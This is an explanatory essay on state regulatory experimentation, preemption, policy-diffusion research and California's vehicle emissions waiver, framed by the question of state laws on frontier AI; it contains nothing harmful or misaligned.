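# What State Regulatory Experiments Have Contributed to Governing New Technology, and What They Imply for Frontier AI

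## What does it mean for a state to experiment with regulation?

American states have often regulated new technologies before the national government did. California limited car exhaust in the 1960s, and state legislatures later wrote the country's first laws on data breaches, on companies' use of fingerprints and face scans, and on self-driving cars. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) calls the states "regulators of first resort" in fields where Congress has been slow to legislate. Such a rule is a policy experiment in a loose sense, because one government adopts it and its results could inform others, whether or not anybody designed it as a test. People who favor state regulation say the country learns from these experiments, while people who want a single national rule say the main effect is that companies spend money complying with different rules. Both are claims about what happened,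 and which one is right may vary by technology.

The argument now extends to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. State laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the companies that develop them, and as of December 2026 Congress has not decided whether to override those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a large spending bill (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025).

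### What states may regulate

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, including power over commerce between the states. A state needs no such grant and holds a general power to govern, which the Supreme Court calls the police power. It covers public health, safety and welfare. A state can license doctors, supervise insurers or require a warning label without needing permission from the federal Constitution.

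A state can still lose that authority to Congress. Under the Constitution, federal law is supreme and can displace state law, which is called *preemption*. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two kinds. Express preemption comes from the words of a federal statute or regulation. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Implied preemption comes from the structure and purpose of federal law. The Supreme Court has held that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, so a state cannot add its own radiation-safety rules for reactors. Courts also find implied preemption when a firm cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs a federal goal. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional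 powers, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

Congress can also choose how much room to leave states. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Under the Clean Water Act, states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

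Where Congress has passed nothing, states still face the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a doctrine that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. They use it to strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. For a law that treats local and outside firms alike, the main test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as weighing the burden on commerce against the local benefit. The doctrine still leaves states room to regulate goods produced elsewhere. In May 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even if the farm is in another state. The decision on the whole narrowed the doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal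 Welfare Law* (2023).

Supporters of broad preemption usually cite the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents, as Adkins and colleagues summarize their arguments, cite democratic accountability, the gaps that state courts fill, and the value of policy experimentation.

### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma's legislature declared making and selling ice a public business, much like supplying gas or water. Ice makers needed a license from the state's Corporation Commission, which could refuse one to a newcomer if existing plants already met the community's needs. The New State Ice Company had a license in Oklahoma City and had invested $500,000 there. When Liebmann bought land in the city and began building a rival plant without applying for a license, the company sued to stop him.

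The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Six justices held that the restriction violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that ice was an ordinary trade, like baking or shoemaking, and that the rule tended to shut out new firms and foster monopoly. He added that a state could not save such a rule "merely by calling" it experimental.

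Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Harlan Stone. Most of the dissent is about the ice business. A plant serves a small area and has high fixed costs, so a second plant in a town that already has enough ice tends to set off ruinous price cutting. Only six or seven localities in Oklahoma had even a semblance of competition, so most of the state had none to protect. The commission had regulated ice companies for 17 years under an older statute and had repeatedly asked for clearer powers. Brandeis thought these facts showed that the legislature had acted reasonably, and that a court should not judge whether it had also acted wisely.

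Brandeis then turned to the Depression. Some businessmen were proposing that government control entry into whole industries, as Oklahoma had done with ice. Brandeis did not endorse the idea. He called the objections "obvious and grave" and said nobody knew whether it would work. But he argued that the sciences had advanced by trial and error and that governments needed the same freedom. In a well-known passage, he wrote that one "courageous State" could, if its people wanted, "serve as a laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

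Brandeis's dissent criticized the Court for using the due process clause to stop legislatures from trying things, and asked for power to experiment "in the States and the Nation" alike. Preemption was not at issue because Congress had not tried to displace Oklahoma's law. Brandeis's side eventually prevailed on the constitutional point. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* notes that later decisions recognizing broad legislative authority have effectively superseded the ruling, though the Court never overruled it.

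So the dissent argues for letting states try, but its evidence is too weak to show that they learn from trying. Brandeis reported that ice service improved after 1925 and that ice began to reach rural communities without plants of their own, but this is a before-and-after comparison within one state. Some of the testimony about better service came from the secretary of the ice makers' association, and the license requirement protected that association's members from new competitors. Ice consumption was also growing anyway, from 712 pounds per person in 1919 to 1,157 pounds in 1929 according to an industry witness, so some of Oklahoma's improvement would probably have come without the law.

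The assumption that an experiment carries no risk for other states also suited ice unusually well. As Brandeis pointed out, ice melts and freight is expensive, so a distant plant cannot compete with one in town. Cars and software cross state lines much more easily.

### Copying and learning

According to a footnote in the dissent, Arkansas passed a similar ice law in 1929, though its supreme court threw out the part that let officials refuse newcomers. Legislators also introduced bills declaring ice a public utility in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. If those legislators were following Oklahoma, as seems likely, this is *policy diffusion*, the spread of a policy from one government to others for any reason. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, quotes a common definition in which one government's earlier choices "systematically" condition another's decisions,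 so two states that adopt the same rule independently are not an example.

Diffusion can happen without anyone looking at results. Gilardi (2016) reports that political scientists generally agree on three broad mechanisms: learning, emulation and competition. A legislature may copy a tax break because it fears losing employers to a neighbor. It may also copy a political ally. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives the example of Republican-controlled states imitating one another's voter identification laws.

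*Policy learning* is a narrower term for diffusion or revision that happens because a government saw how a policy performed. *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) cites a similar definition, in which new information lets officials update their beliefs about what a policy does. On Brandeis's account, Oklahoma had learned in this way from its own rules. Under the old statute, the commission could act against an ice company only after finding that the company had a virtual monopoly in its community. Year after year the commission told the governor that complaints kept coming and its powers were unclear, and in 1925 the legislature dropped the requirement. The footnote gives no reason for Arkansas's copying, so it is unclear whether Arkansas learned anything from Oklahoma.

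State experiments can also produce *fragmentation*, meaning differences between jurisdictions' rules that force firms to duplicate work or meet conflicting demands. Suppose one state requires websites to ask permission before collecting personal data, while another requires only a way to opt out. A company operating in both states must build two systems or apply the stricter rule everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center lists conflicting consent standards among businesses' complaints about state privacy laws. Not every difference is fragmentation, since a truck driver can adjust to a new speed limit by reading the sign at the border. Although variation between states can burden national companies, researchers need it to compare one rule with another.

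### What a state rule can contribute

A state rule can be worth having even if no other government learns from it, most directly because it can protect the state's own residents. For example, Tennessee's 2024 law gives musicians there legal protection against unauthorized AI cloning of their voices.

A rule can also show whether a requirement works, what it costs and how firms try to get around it. This information is the benefit people expect when they call states laboratories, and it depends on someone keeping records and someone else reading them.

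Finally, a state rule can put pressure on industry or Congress. A company may find it cheaper to sell one product nationwide than to make a separate version for California, in which case California law shapes what people buy in Ohio. Once several states have acted, companies may also ask Congress for a national rule. Either can happen without evidence that the state rule was good. Even successful pressure is not clearly a benefit, since critics object that California's influence binds people in other states who cannot vote there.

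People debating preemption often conflate these. A change in business practice across the country is evidence that a state law exerted pressure, but not that anyone found out whether the new practice was better.

### How to tell whether anyone learned

In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen (2018) say a policy experiment involves a hypothesis, differing policies, control of other influences, data and analysis, documentation, and repetition with adjustments. They treat these as matters of degree and count messy "tin-standard" efforts as experiments, along with randomized trials. They also doubt that states experiment nearly as often as the usual theory of federalism assumes.

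Few state laws began as trials of any sort. For judging afterward whether another government learned from one, four conditions are enough:

1. The rules differed between places, or between periods in the same place.
2. People could observe the outcomes the rule was meant to change.
3. They could attribute a change in those outcomes to the rule, with reasonable confidence.
4. Another government changed course because of what they found.

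The first three are a simplified version of experimental design, and the last comes from the definition of learning. "Changed course" includes deciding against a rule that failed elsewhere, which is easy to overlook because it produces no statute. A state that uses evidence to improve its own law has also learned something, but no other government has yet learned from it.

In a hypothetical case, State A requires every portable heater sold there to have a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. State B, next door and about the same size, has no such rule. Fire departments in both states record the cause of each house fire, so the outcome is observable. In the year before the rule, each state has 200 heater fires. Two years later, State A has 120 and State B has 180.

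A fairer estimate is that the switch prevented 60 fires in State A, rather than the 80 its governor announces. Fires also fell by 20 in State B, which had no such rule, perhaps because the winter was mild, and the same winter would have reduced fires in State A. The estimate of 60 assumes that nothing else affecting fires changed only in State A. If its fire departments also gave away thousands of new heaters that year, nobody could tell from these figures how many of those 60 fires the switch prevented.

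Now State C adopts the same rule. If its legislators acted because they read the fire figures, State C learned from State A. If they acted because the governor belongs to the same party, or because a switch manufacturer lobbied them, the policy spread without any learning. The text of State C's law would be the same either way, so evidence of learning has to come from hearings, reports, or changes to the rule that address what went wrong in State A.

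The pressure a rule puts on manufacturers can also make its effects harder to measure. Suppose the manufacturers put the switch in every heater to avoid making two kinds. Fires then fall in State B as well, even though it passed no law. The gap between the states closes, and a researcher who looks only at which state has the law could conclude that the switch does nothing.

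## Do governments learn from one another's policies?

Researchers usually study policy diffusion by recording when each government adopted a law and looking for patterns in the order. Much of the work on American states goes back to Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), which examined why some states adopt new programs sooner than others. Walker scored each state by how early, on average, it adopted a range of programs. The leaders tended to be larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan, and other states tended to follow leaders in their region.

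Later data support only part of this. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 and counted how often each state adopted a policy in the first year that any state had it. A large urban share predicted going first, but a large population or high income did not. California went first most often and Connecticut ranked near the top, but Texas and Florida were in the middle. Population and income also did not predict how quickly a state adopted policies that others had started. The data gave more support to Walker's regional pattern, since states were more likely to adopt a policy that nearby states already had.

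### Four reasons to copy a neighbor

A state might follow its neighbors for several reasons, and most studies cannot separate them. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them using anti-smoking laws. They recorded when each of the 675 largest American cities first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes between 1975 and 2000. For each year a city had not yet acted, they estimated how its odds of acting depended on what other governments had done. They controlled for city traits such as income and education, and for the state's smoking rate.

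Shipan and Volden tested for learning, competition, imitation (their word for emulation) and coercion. Competition meant the fear that smokers would drive to restaurants in the next town. They compare imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. Coercion meant that a state passed its own law or forbade local ones.

| Mechanism | How Shipan and Volden measured it | Change in a city's odds of adopting, each mechanism tested alone |
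|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in cities with the same restriction | Up 49% for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the restriction, relative to the city's own | Down 33% for a one-standard-deviation increase |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city has the restriction | About three times as high |
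| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law, and whether state law preempts local ones | Down 26% with a state law, down 94% with preemption |

These measures overlap because people in the nearest larger city also count toward the state's population. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the learning estimate fell by about a fifth. The imitation estimate fell by more than half, leaving a city's odds of acting about 58 percent higher if its larger neighbor had acted. They also tested timing, since a city that wants to look like a leader should copy it quickly, while evidence about a law stays useful for years. When they used other governments' policies from two years earlier, the imitation effect dropped by nearly half and the learning and competition effects by less than a quarter.

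Larger cities responded more to adoptions across the state and less to those of their nearest larger neighbor. This imitation effect disappeared once a city had about 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden think larger governments have more capacity to study what others have done.

Preemption had by far the largest effect, and the tobacco industry pursued it to stop local laws. North Carolina's preemption law gave local governments three months to pass smoking rules that would remain in force. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before, a rush that had little to do with learning.

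The study's weak point is its measure of learning. Shipan and Volden could not observe how well each city's rules worked, so they measured the "opportunity to learn" instead. They defend this on the grounds that other research found anti-smoking laws effective and that cities rarely repealed them. But a city council could join a statewide trend without looking at any results, and the measure would still count that as learning.

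### Did states copy what worked?

Better evidence of learning would show that governments copy successful policies more often than failed ones. Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) looked for this in the Children's Health Insurance Program, a federal program that helps states insure children from low-income families. States could design their own versions and often changed them. Volden paired each state with every other state in each year from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether the first had moved its policy toward the second's.

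States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply following their neighbors. These findings are some of the most direct evidence that states learn from one another, because they connect copying to results.

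However, Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) showed that this method, the usual way of comparing pairs of states, can severely overstate copying. When a state adopts a policy that others already have, it becomes more like them, and the method can count this as copying even if its legislators never looked at what the other states did. This bias could affect Volden's result if the successful states were also early adopters.

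The Center for the Study of Federalism points out that legislators can also learn from a policy's political success. For example, a governor who sees a colleague win reelection after signing a popular law learns about the law's political appeal, but perhaps nothing about its effects.

### Adopting alike without watching each other

States can also adopt the same policy because they face the same problem. Suppose several neighboring states have rising deaths from prescription opioids, and each passes a law to track prescriptions. The law would appear to spread across the region even if no legislature had looked at another's results.

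Volden, Ting and Carpenter's *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) shows that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. In the model, governments choose among policies over two periods. They know where each policy stands ideologically but not how well it works, which they may discover after the first period. In one version a government sees only its own results, and in the other it also sees other governments' results. Both versions produce similar patterns of adoption.

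Christian Adam, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from a computer simulation, in which clusters of similar policies often suggested diffusion that had not occurred. Adam recommends looking instead for governments that change their policies while their politics stay the same. A new party in power cannot explain such a change, so it is more likely to reflect new information.

### Party has overtaken geography

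DellaVigna and Kim also asked what predicts the spread of a policy once a state has introduced it. For each state, they took the third of other states most similar to it in some respect, such as geography or politics, and checked whether more of them had adopted the policy than would be expected by chance. For example, if 16 states have a policy, about 5 of a given state's 15 nearest neighbors would have it by chance, so finding 10 would be strong evidence of regional clustering. They then estimated how well this clustering predicted the state's own decision, using a scale that lets geography and politics be compared.

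Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36), but the coefficient for similar presidential voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48. By the 2010s the strongest predictor, at 0.64, was adoption by other states where the same party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

Voters' opinions do not seem to explain the role of party control. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of those opinions, along with migration between states, the coefficient for party control since 2000 fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that when one party gained full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the state's yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward that party rose by about 2 percentage points, a large change when the usual chance was 5 percent or less. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

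Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is a clear example of the change. After Congress created it in 1965, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. After the Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to cover more people, Democratic states expanded the program first. Republican states held back, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited and the federal government was paying at least 90 percent of the cost.

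Policies that spread along party lines could still reflect learning, if legislators mainly study states run by their own party. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the 602 policies worked. But in a smaller group that economists had evaluated, the influence of party grew for both effective and ineffective policies, which is hard to explain if parties were simply sharing good evidence.

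*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with local officials. Municipal officials received descriptions of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies and were offered a chance to learn more. Those ideologically opposed to a policy were less interested, but stressing that it had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome their reluctance. Officials inclined to support a policy were less willing to learn about it from the other party. Officials who want to read about a policy may not enact it, but the result suggests that good evidence can overcome ideological resistance if it reaches the right people.

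### Who pays for the experiment?

Governments may also produce too few results for others to learn from. Suppose a trial costs the state that runs it $10 million and gives each of the 50 states information worth $3 million. The information is worth $150 million in total, so the country would gain $140 million. But the state that runs the trial loses $7 million, while the others get the information free. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to run the trial, and if they all wait, it never happens.

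A large state might run the trial anyway. If the value of the information rises with population, California, with almost 12 percent of Americans, would gain about $17 million and come out ahead even if it paid the full cost. Texas would gain about $14 million, so it also has a reason to run the trial, but it would do better to let California go first.

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) is the classic statement of this free-rider problem in a federal system. Politicians seeking reelection have a further reason to wait, because voters may punish them for a failed trial, while politicians elsewhere can copy a successful one without taking the risk.

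States often pass new laws, mostly because they expect those laws to help their own residents. Oklahoma, for example, wanted better ice service regardless of whether Arkansas learned from it. The free-rider problem probably applies more to evaluating laws than to passing them, because collecting data before and after a law takes effect, and comparing them with data from places without the law, costs money and mostly benefits other states. We should therefore expect many new state laws and few good studies of them.

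Free-riding can also affect which policies states try, possibly for the better. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) found that independent governments may test a wider variety of policies than a central government that tests one at a time, because a local government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbor's trial.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, are less optimistic about variety. In their model, every state wants policies that work well, but states disagree about which kind of policy they prefer. A state will copy another's successful policy only if it finds that kind of policy acceptable. Suppose one state prefers to reduce road deaths through stricter policing and another through safer road design. If the first tests a mixture of the two, the second can wait and copy it. If the first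 tests policing alone, the second will not want to copy it and has to run its own trial, from which the first may learn. Each state therefore has an incentive to choose a policy that the other will not copy. The country would be better off if they chose more similar policies, because each could then use the other's results.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to impose a common policy after the states have experimented. States that expect this compete to have their own version chosen, so they experiment more and pick policies that others could accept. The remedy depends on the central government waiting for the trials and then choosing well.

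### What China's policy trials show

China's central government has run policy trials on a scale no American state could match. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, call the effort "among the most systematic in history". They used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. Typically, some localities try a policy before the central government decides whether to extend it nationwide. This avoids the free-rider problem because the government that orders the trial also benefits from what the whole country learns.

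The trials still gave misleading results, partly because the test sites were unrepresentative. According to Wang and Yang's 2021 working paper, the sites in more than 80 percent of the experiments were more economically developed than other places. This matters when a policy works better in some places than others. Suppose a loan program raises incomes by 6 percent in rich counties and 1 percent in poor ones. A trial held only in rich counties would suggest a gain of 6 percent, but the average gain would be 3.5 percent in a country divided equally between the two.

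Local politicians also had career reasons to make the trials succeed, and they put in more effort than other localities did when the policy went national. The trial results therefore reflected both the policy and the extra effort.

Wang and Yang find that the central government only partly allowed for both problems. When a trial site did well because it was rich or because land values happened to rise, the government credited some of that success to the policy. After a policy spread across the country, the places most like the trial sites gained the most, so choosing national policies this way may have favored richer regions.

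American states have a version of the same problem, because they choose whether to adopt a law. A state that adopts a law first probably has more public support for it and more officials who want it to succeed than a state that copies it later, so even an accurate measurement of the law's effect in the first state may overstate its effect in the second.

### When learning is likely

The two American health insurance programs suggest when states are likely to learn from one another. Both offered states federal money to insure people with low incomes. In the children's program, states that had already agreed to take part were adjusting the details, and they tended to copy what had worked. In the Medicaid expansion, states had to accept or reject the central part of a law that divided the parties, and they mostly decided along party lines. Learning is probably easier once governments agree on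 a goal and need a cheaper or better way to reach it. It also helps if they measure results the same way, as they can when counting uninsured children.

A government's capacity also affects how well it learns. Shipan and Volden found that larger cities were better at learning, and they cite their own earlier work showing that states with more professional legislatures learned more readily from their cities. A part-time legislature with few staff is more likely to copy a law's text than to study its effects.

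Finally, a state has to wait for a law's results to learn from them. A law may take a year to come into force and several more to have measurable effects, so a state that copies it within months cannot be responding to those effects. DellaVigna and Kim found that state policies have spread faster since 2000 than in earlier decades, which leaves less time to find out whether they work.

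## How did California's emissions authority shape national car standards?

California and the federal government have both limited car exhaust since the 1960s, so each has had decades to see how the other's rules worked. California's rules grew out of Los Angeles smog. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight turns hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides into ozone, a main ingredient of the smog, and that cars were a large source of both. In 1959 the state legislature told its public health department to set air quality standards and determine the exhaust limits needed to meet them. The vehicle standards that followed were the country's first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

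A 1960 California law made exhaust controls compulsory only after a state board had approved at least two working devices. Carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then complied by modifying the engines in their 1966 models. This showed California that the industry could move faster than it had said, which would have been hard to establish at a hearing.

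Congress authorized national emissions limits in 1965, and they took effect with the 1968 models. A 1979 appeals court decision described them as "largely borrowed from California". Judge Beryl Howell quotes that description in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the state's authority.

### One exception to a national rule

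By 1967 carmakers feared that other states would write their own standards. Congress responded with express preemption, barring states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Early discussions favored applying the ban to all 50 states, but California's members of Congress negotiated an exception. They pointed to the state's unusual pollution and its head start in controlling it, and promised that the rest of the country would benefit. Senator George Murphy said California would "act as a testing agent for various types of controls".

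The exception is a *waiver*, which is federal permission for California to enforce its own vehicle standards despite the general ban. The law covers any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had, though the law does not mention it by name.

To get a waiver under section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act, California first determines that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, holds a hearing and takes comments. It must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

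1. California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it had no reasonable basis.
2. California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
3. The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs the EPA's own vehicle rules and makes it consider technical feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

The EPA cannot refuse a waiver simply because it would have chosen a different policy, and opponents of the waiver carry the burden of proof. California has made more than 100 requests since 1967, and the agency has refused only one outright.

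Since 1977, Section 177 has let other states with approved plans for meeting national air quality standards adopt California's vehicle standards instead of the federal ones, without needing their own waiver. Their standards must be identical to California's, and manufacturers must have at least two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred these states from forcing carmakers to build a "third vehicle" different from both the federal and the California versions.

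These provisions limit the country to two sets of standards. If Vermont wants cleaner cars than federal law requires, it can adopt California's limit, but it cannot choose one between the two. By April 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California estimates that, together with it, they accounted for about 40 percent of the country's new cars and light trucks. A carmaker could design for both sets of standards or build every car to the stricter one.

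The cap works less well when a rule applies to a company's average sales rather than to each car. Suppose two states both limit the average carbon dioxide emissions of the vehicles a company sells there to 300 grams per mile. The company makes a sedan that emits 200 grams and a pickup that emits 400. In the first state, 60 percent of its customers buy the sedan, so its average is 280 and it complies. In the second, only 40 percent do, so its average is 320 and it does not. Carmakers reasonably objected to this, and in 2009 California agreed to let them combine their sales across the states that followed its greenhouse gas rules.

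### Carlson's account of the exchange

The law professor Ann Carlson calls this arrangement "iterative federalism" (*Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, 2008). Federal law gives California power that other states lack and holds it to national air quality standards. California adopts an ambitious vehicle standard, the federal government usually follows within a year or two, and California tightens its rules again. Carlson counts at least nine rounds.

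Carlson attributes California's rules partly to federal law. California had to meet national air quality standards, which gave it a reason to keep tightening its limits, and the waiver gave its regulators decades of practice. Federal law thus helped build the state agency that later went further than the federal government wanted. Carlson therefore disputes the usual story that states act because Washington has not.

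The arrangement also limited the harm from mistakes. Regulators setting a new standard often do not know what it will cost or whether the technology will work. A limit that proves too strict does less harm in California than it would nationwide. Congress could wait for the results, much as Callander and Harstad recommend in their model of state experiments.

Carlson, Hankins and Stein (2019), in *Shifting Gears*, go further and call the waiver "one of the most successful examples of federalism ever enacted". They wrote this while defending the waiver against revocation, and nobody knows what federal regulators would have done without California. The order in which California and the federal government adopted standards also proves little by itself, since both were responding to the same smog. Individual standards are better evidence because they show what each government knew when it acted.

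### Catalytic converters and tailpipe limits

The federal government was ahead of California for a time on the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, a standard no production car could then meet. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system whose coating helps turn these pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers warned that fitting it to millions of cars at once could disrupt production.

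In 1973 the EPA gave carmakers another year to comply, but it set stricter interim limits for California. A 1975 car could emit 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons per mile there and 1.5 grams elsewhere. The EPA wanted to introduce the catalytic converter in one state first, in case it failed on a large scale. But General Motors decided to fit converters to its 1975 cars nationwide. This helped air quality in other states but removed much of the comparison the EPA had planned.

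Early catalytic converters did little to reduce nitrogen oxides. California tightened its limit on these gases for 1977 models, and Volvo met it with a three-way converter, which treats nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. An oxygen sensor helps keep the engine's mix of air and fuel within the narrow range the converter needs. Stricter federal limits followed in 1981, and three-way converters became standard equipment across the country.

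Carlson reports that between the mid-1960s and 1990, California's efforts led to standards that cut new cars' emissions of all three pollutants by more than 90 percent. Cars pollute more as their equipment wears out, and in 1988 California began requiring new cars to carry diagnostic systems that detect failing emission controls. Congress required them nationwide two years later. After 1990 California limited the average emissions of each company's new cars, and the federal government adopted a slightly weaker version.

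Regulators could test whether a catalytic converter worked without comparing California with another state. They ran the same car through a standard driving cycle in a laboratory and measured its tailpipe emissions with and without the converter. Each rule's effect on air quality is harder to measure, because the number of cars, the miles driven and factory pollution were all changing too. Even after these emissions cuts, California had seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone, a federal appeals court noted in 2024.

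Federal regulators and California learned from each other. The 1970 federal law set the goal that made the catalytic converter necessary, and California's stricter limits then helped show what converters could do.

### The zero-emission vehicle mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's vehicle emissions regulator, set quotas requiring large carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. In practice this meant battery-electric cars, which no large company was then selling in volume. The board later revised the quotas repeatedly.

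| Year of decision | What the board required of large carmakers |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Zero-emission cars to be 2% of sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003 |
| 1996 | No quota until 2003, when the 10% requirement would still apply |
| 1998 | Up to 6 of those 10 percentage points could come from very clean gasoline cars |
| 2001 | As few as 2 of the 10 points had to come from fully zero-emission cars |
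| 2003 | A new start in 2005, with the option of building a small number of fuel-cell cars |
| 2012 | Zero-emission and plug-in hybrid cars to reach about 15% of sales by 2025 |
| 2022 | The same group to reach 35% of 2026 models and 100% of 2035 models |

The board first relaxed its electric-car requirement after an independent panel of battery experts told it in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready for mass production by 1998. In exchange for the delay, carmakers agreed to put demonstration electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner gasoline cars in other states. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its two-seat EV1 electric cars, then ended the program, took the cars back and crushed most of them.

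General Motors and DaimlerChrysler argued in court that by giving credit for fuel-efficient hybrids, the board was regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves to the national government. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, forcing the board to rewrite it the following year.

The mandate failed to meet its original targets. Carmakers had said the batteries were not ready, and this time they were largely right. But the board learned from the failure and changed the rule. The partial credits also encouraged very clean gasoline cars, some of which let almost no fuel evaporate and had emission controls built to last 150,000 miles.

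There is better evidence that the mandate later helped electric cars, though it does not show by how much. Companies that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell credits to those that fell short. Tesla, which made only electric cars and badly needed money, earned about $68 million from credits in the first quarter of 2013 and reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million. China also drew on California's credit system when it wrote its own electric car quotas in 2017.

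By 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth nationwide. The mandate explains only part of this gap, because California also offered rebates and had expensive gasoline and many wealthy buyers. The fall in battery prices that made these cars practical was due in large part to consumer electronics and manufacturing in Asia.

Judges have disagreed about whether the more recent quotas changed what companies sold. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a challenge by fuel producers, partly because the record did not show that carmakers would change their plans for the relevant model years if the rule ended. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, finding that ending California's rules would probably restore at least some fuel sales. The environmental case for the quotas and the industry's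 complaint about cost are both stronger the more the quotas changed sales. If buyers would have chosen as many electric cars anyway, the quotas achieved little and cost carmakers little.

### The dispute over greenhouse gases

In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring lower greenhouse gas emissions from new cars. It asked the EPA for a waiver in 2005. The EPA announced in December 2007 that it would refuse, and issued the formal decision in early 2008. The agency reasoned that carbon dioxide spreads evenly around the world, so California had no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" to justify a special rule.

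The disagreement is over whether California must need each standard separately or only a vehicle program of its own. Under the first reading, a rule on carbon dioxide is vulnerable because one state's cars barely affect the global climate. Under the second, California's smog is enough to establish the need. The EPA adopted the second reading in 2009 and granted the waiver. California also argued that climate change did particular damage there by worsening ozone, wildfires and water shortages.

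The 2009 waiver was part of a bargain among the Obama administration, California and the carmakers. The federal government wrote national greenhouse gas standards, California agreed to accept cars that met them, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuit against California's rules. This was a form of *substituted compliance*, in which meeting an equivalent federal standard counts as meeting the state one. It let carmakers build a single national fleet. In 2013 the EPA granted another waiver, covering greenhouse gas and zero-emission rules for cars up to the 2025 model year.

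The bargain ended under the next president. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the greenhouse gas and zero-emission parts of the 2013 waiver, returning to the view that California must need each standard. It also argued that federal fuel economy law preempted state limits on carbon dioxide, because a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns. The District of Columbia and the 14 other states that had adopted California's greenhouse gas standards could no longer enforce them either. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep cutting emissions, in part because they had already invested in doing so. General Motors and Toyota sided with the federal government in court.

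The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022. In December 2024 it granted another for the rule that would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

In February 2025 the second Trump administration instead sent that waiver and two others, covering trucks, to Congress under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. It then bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

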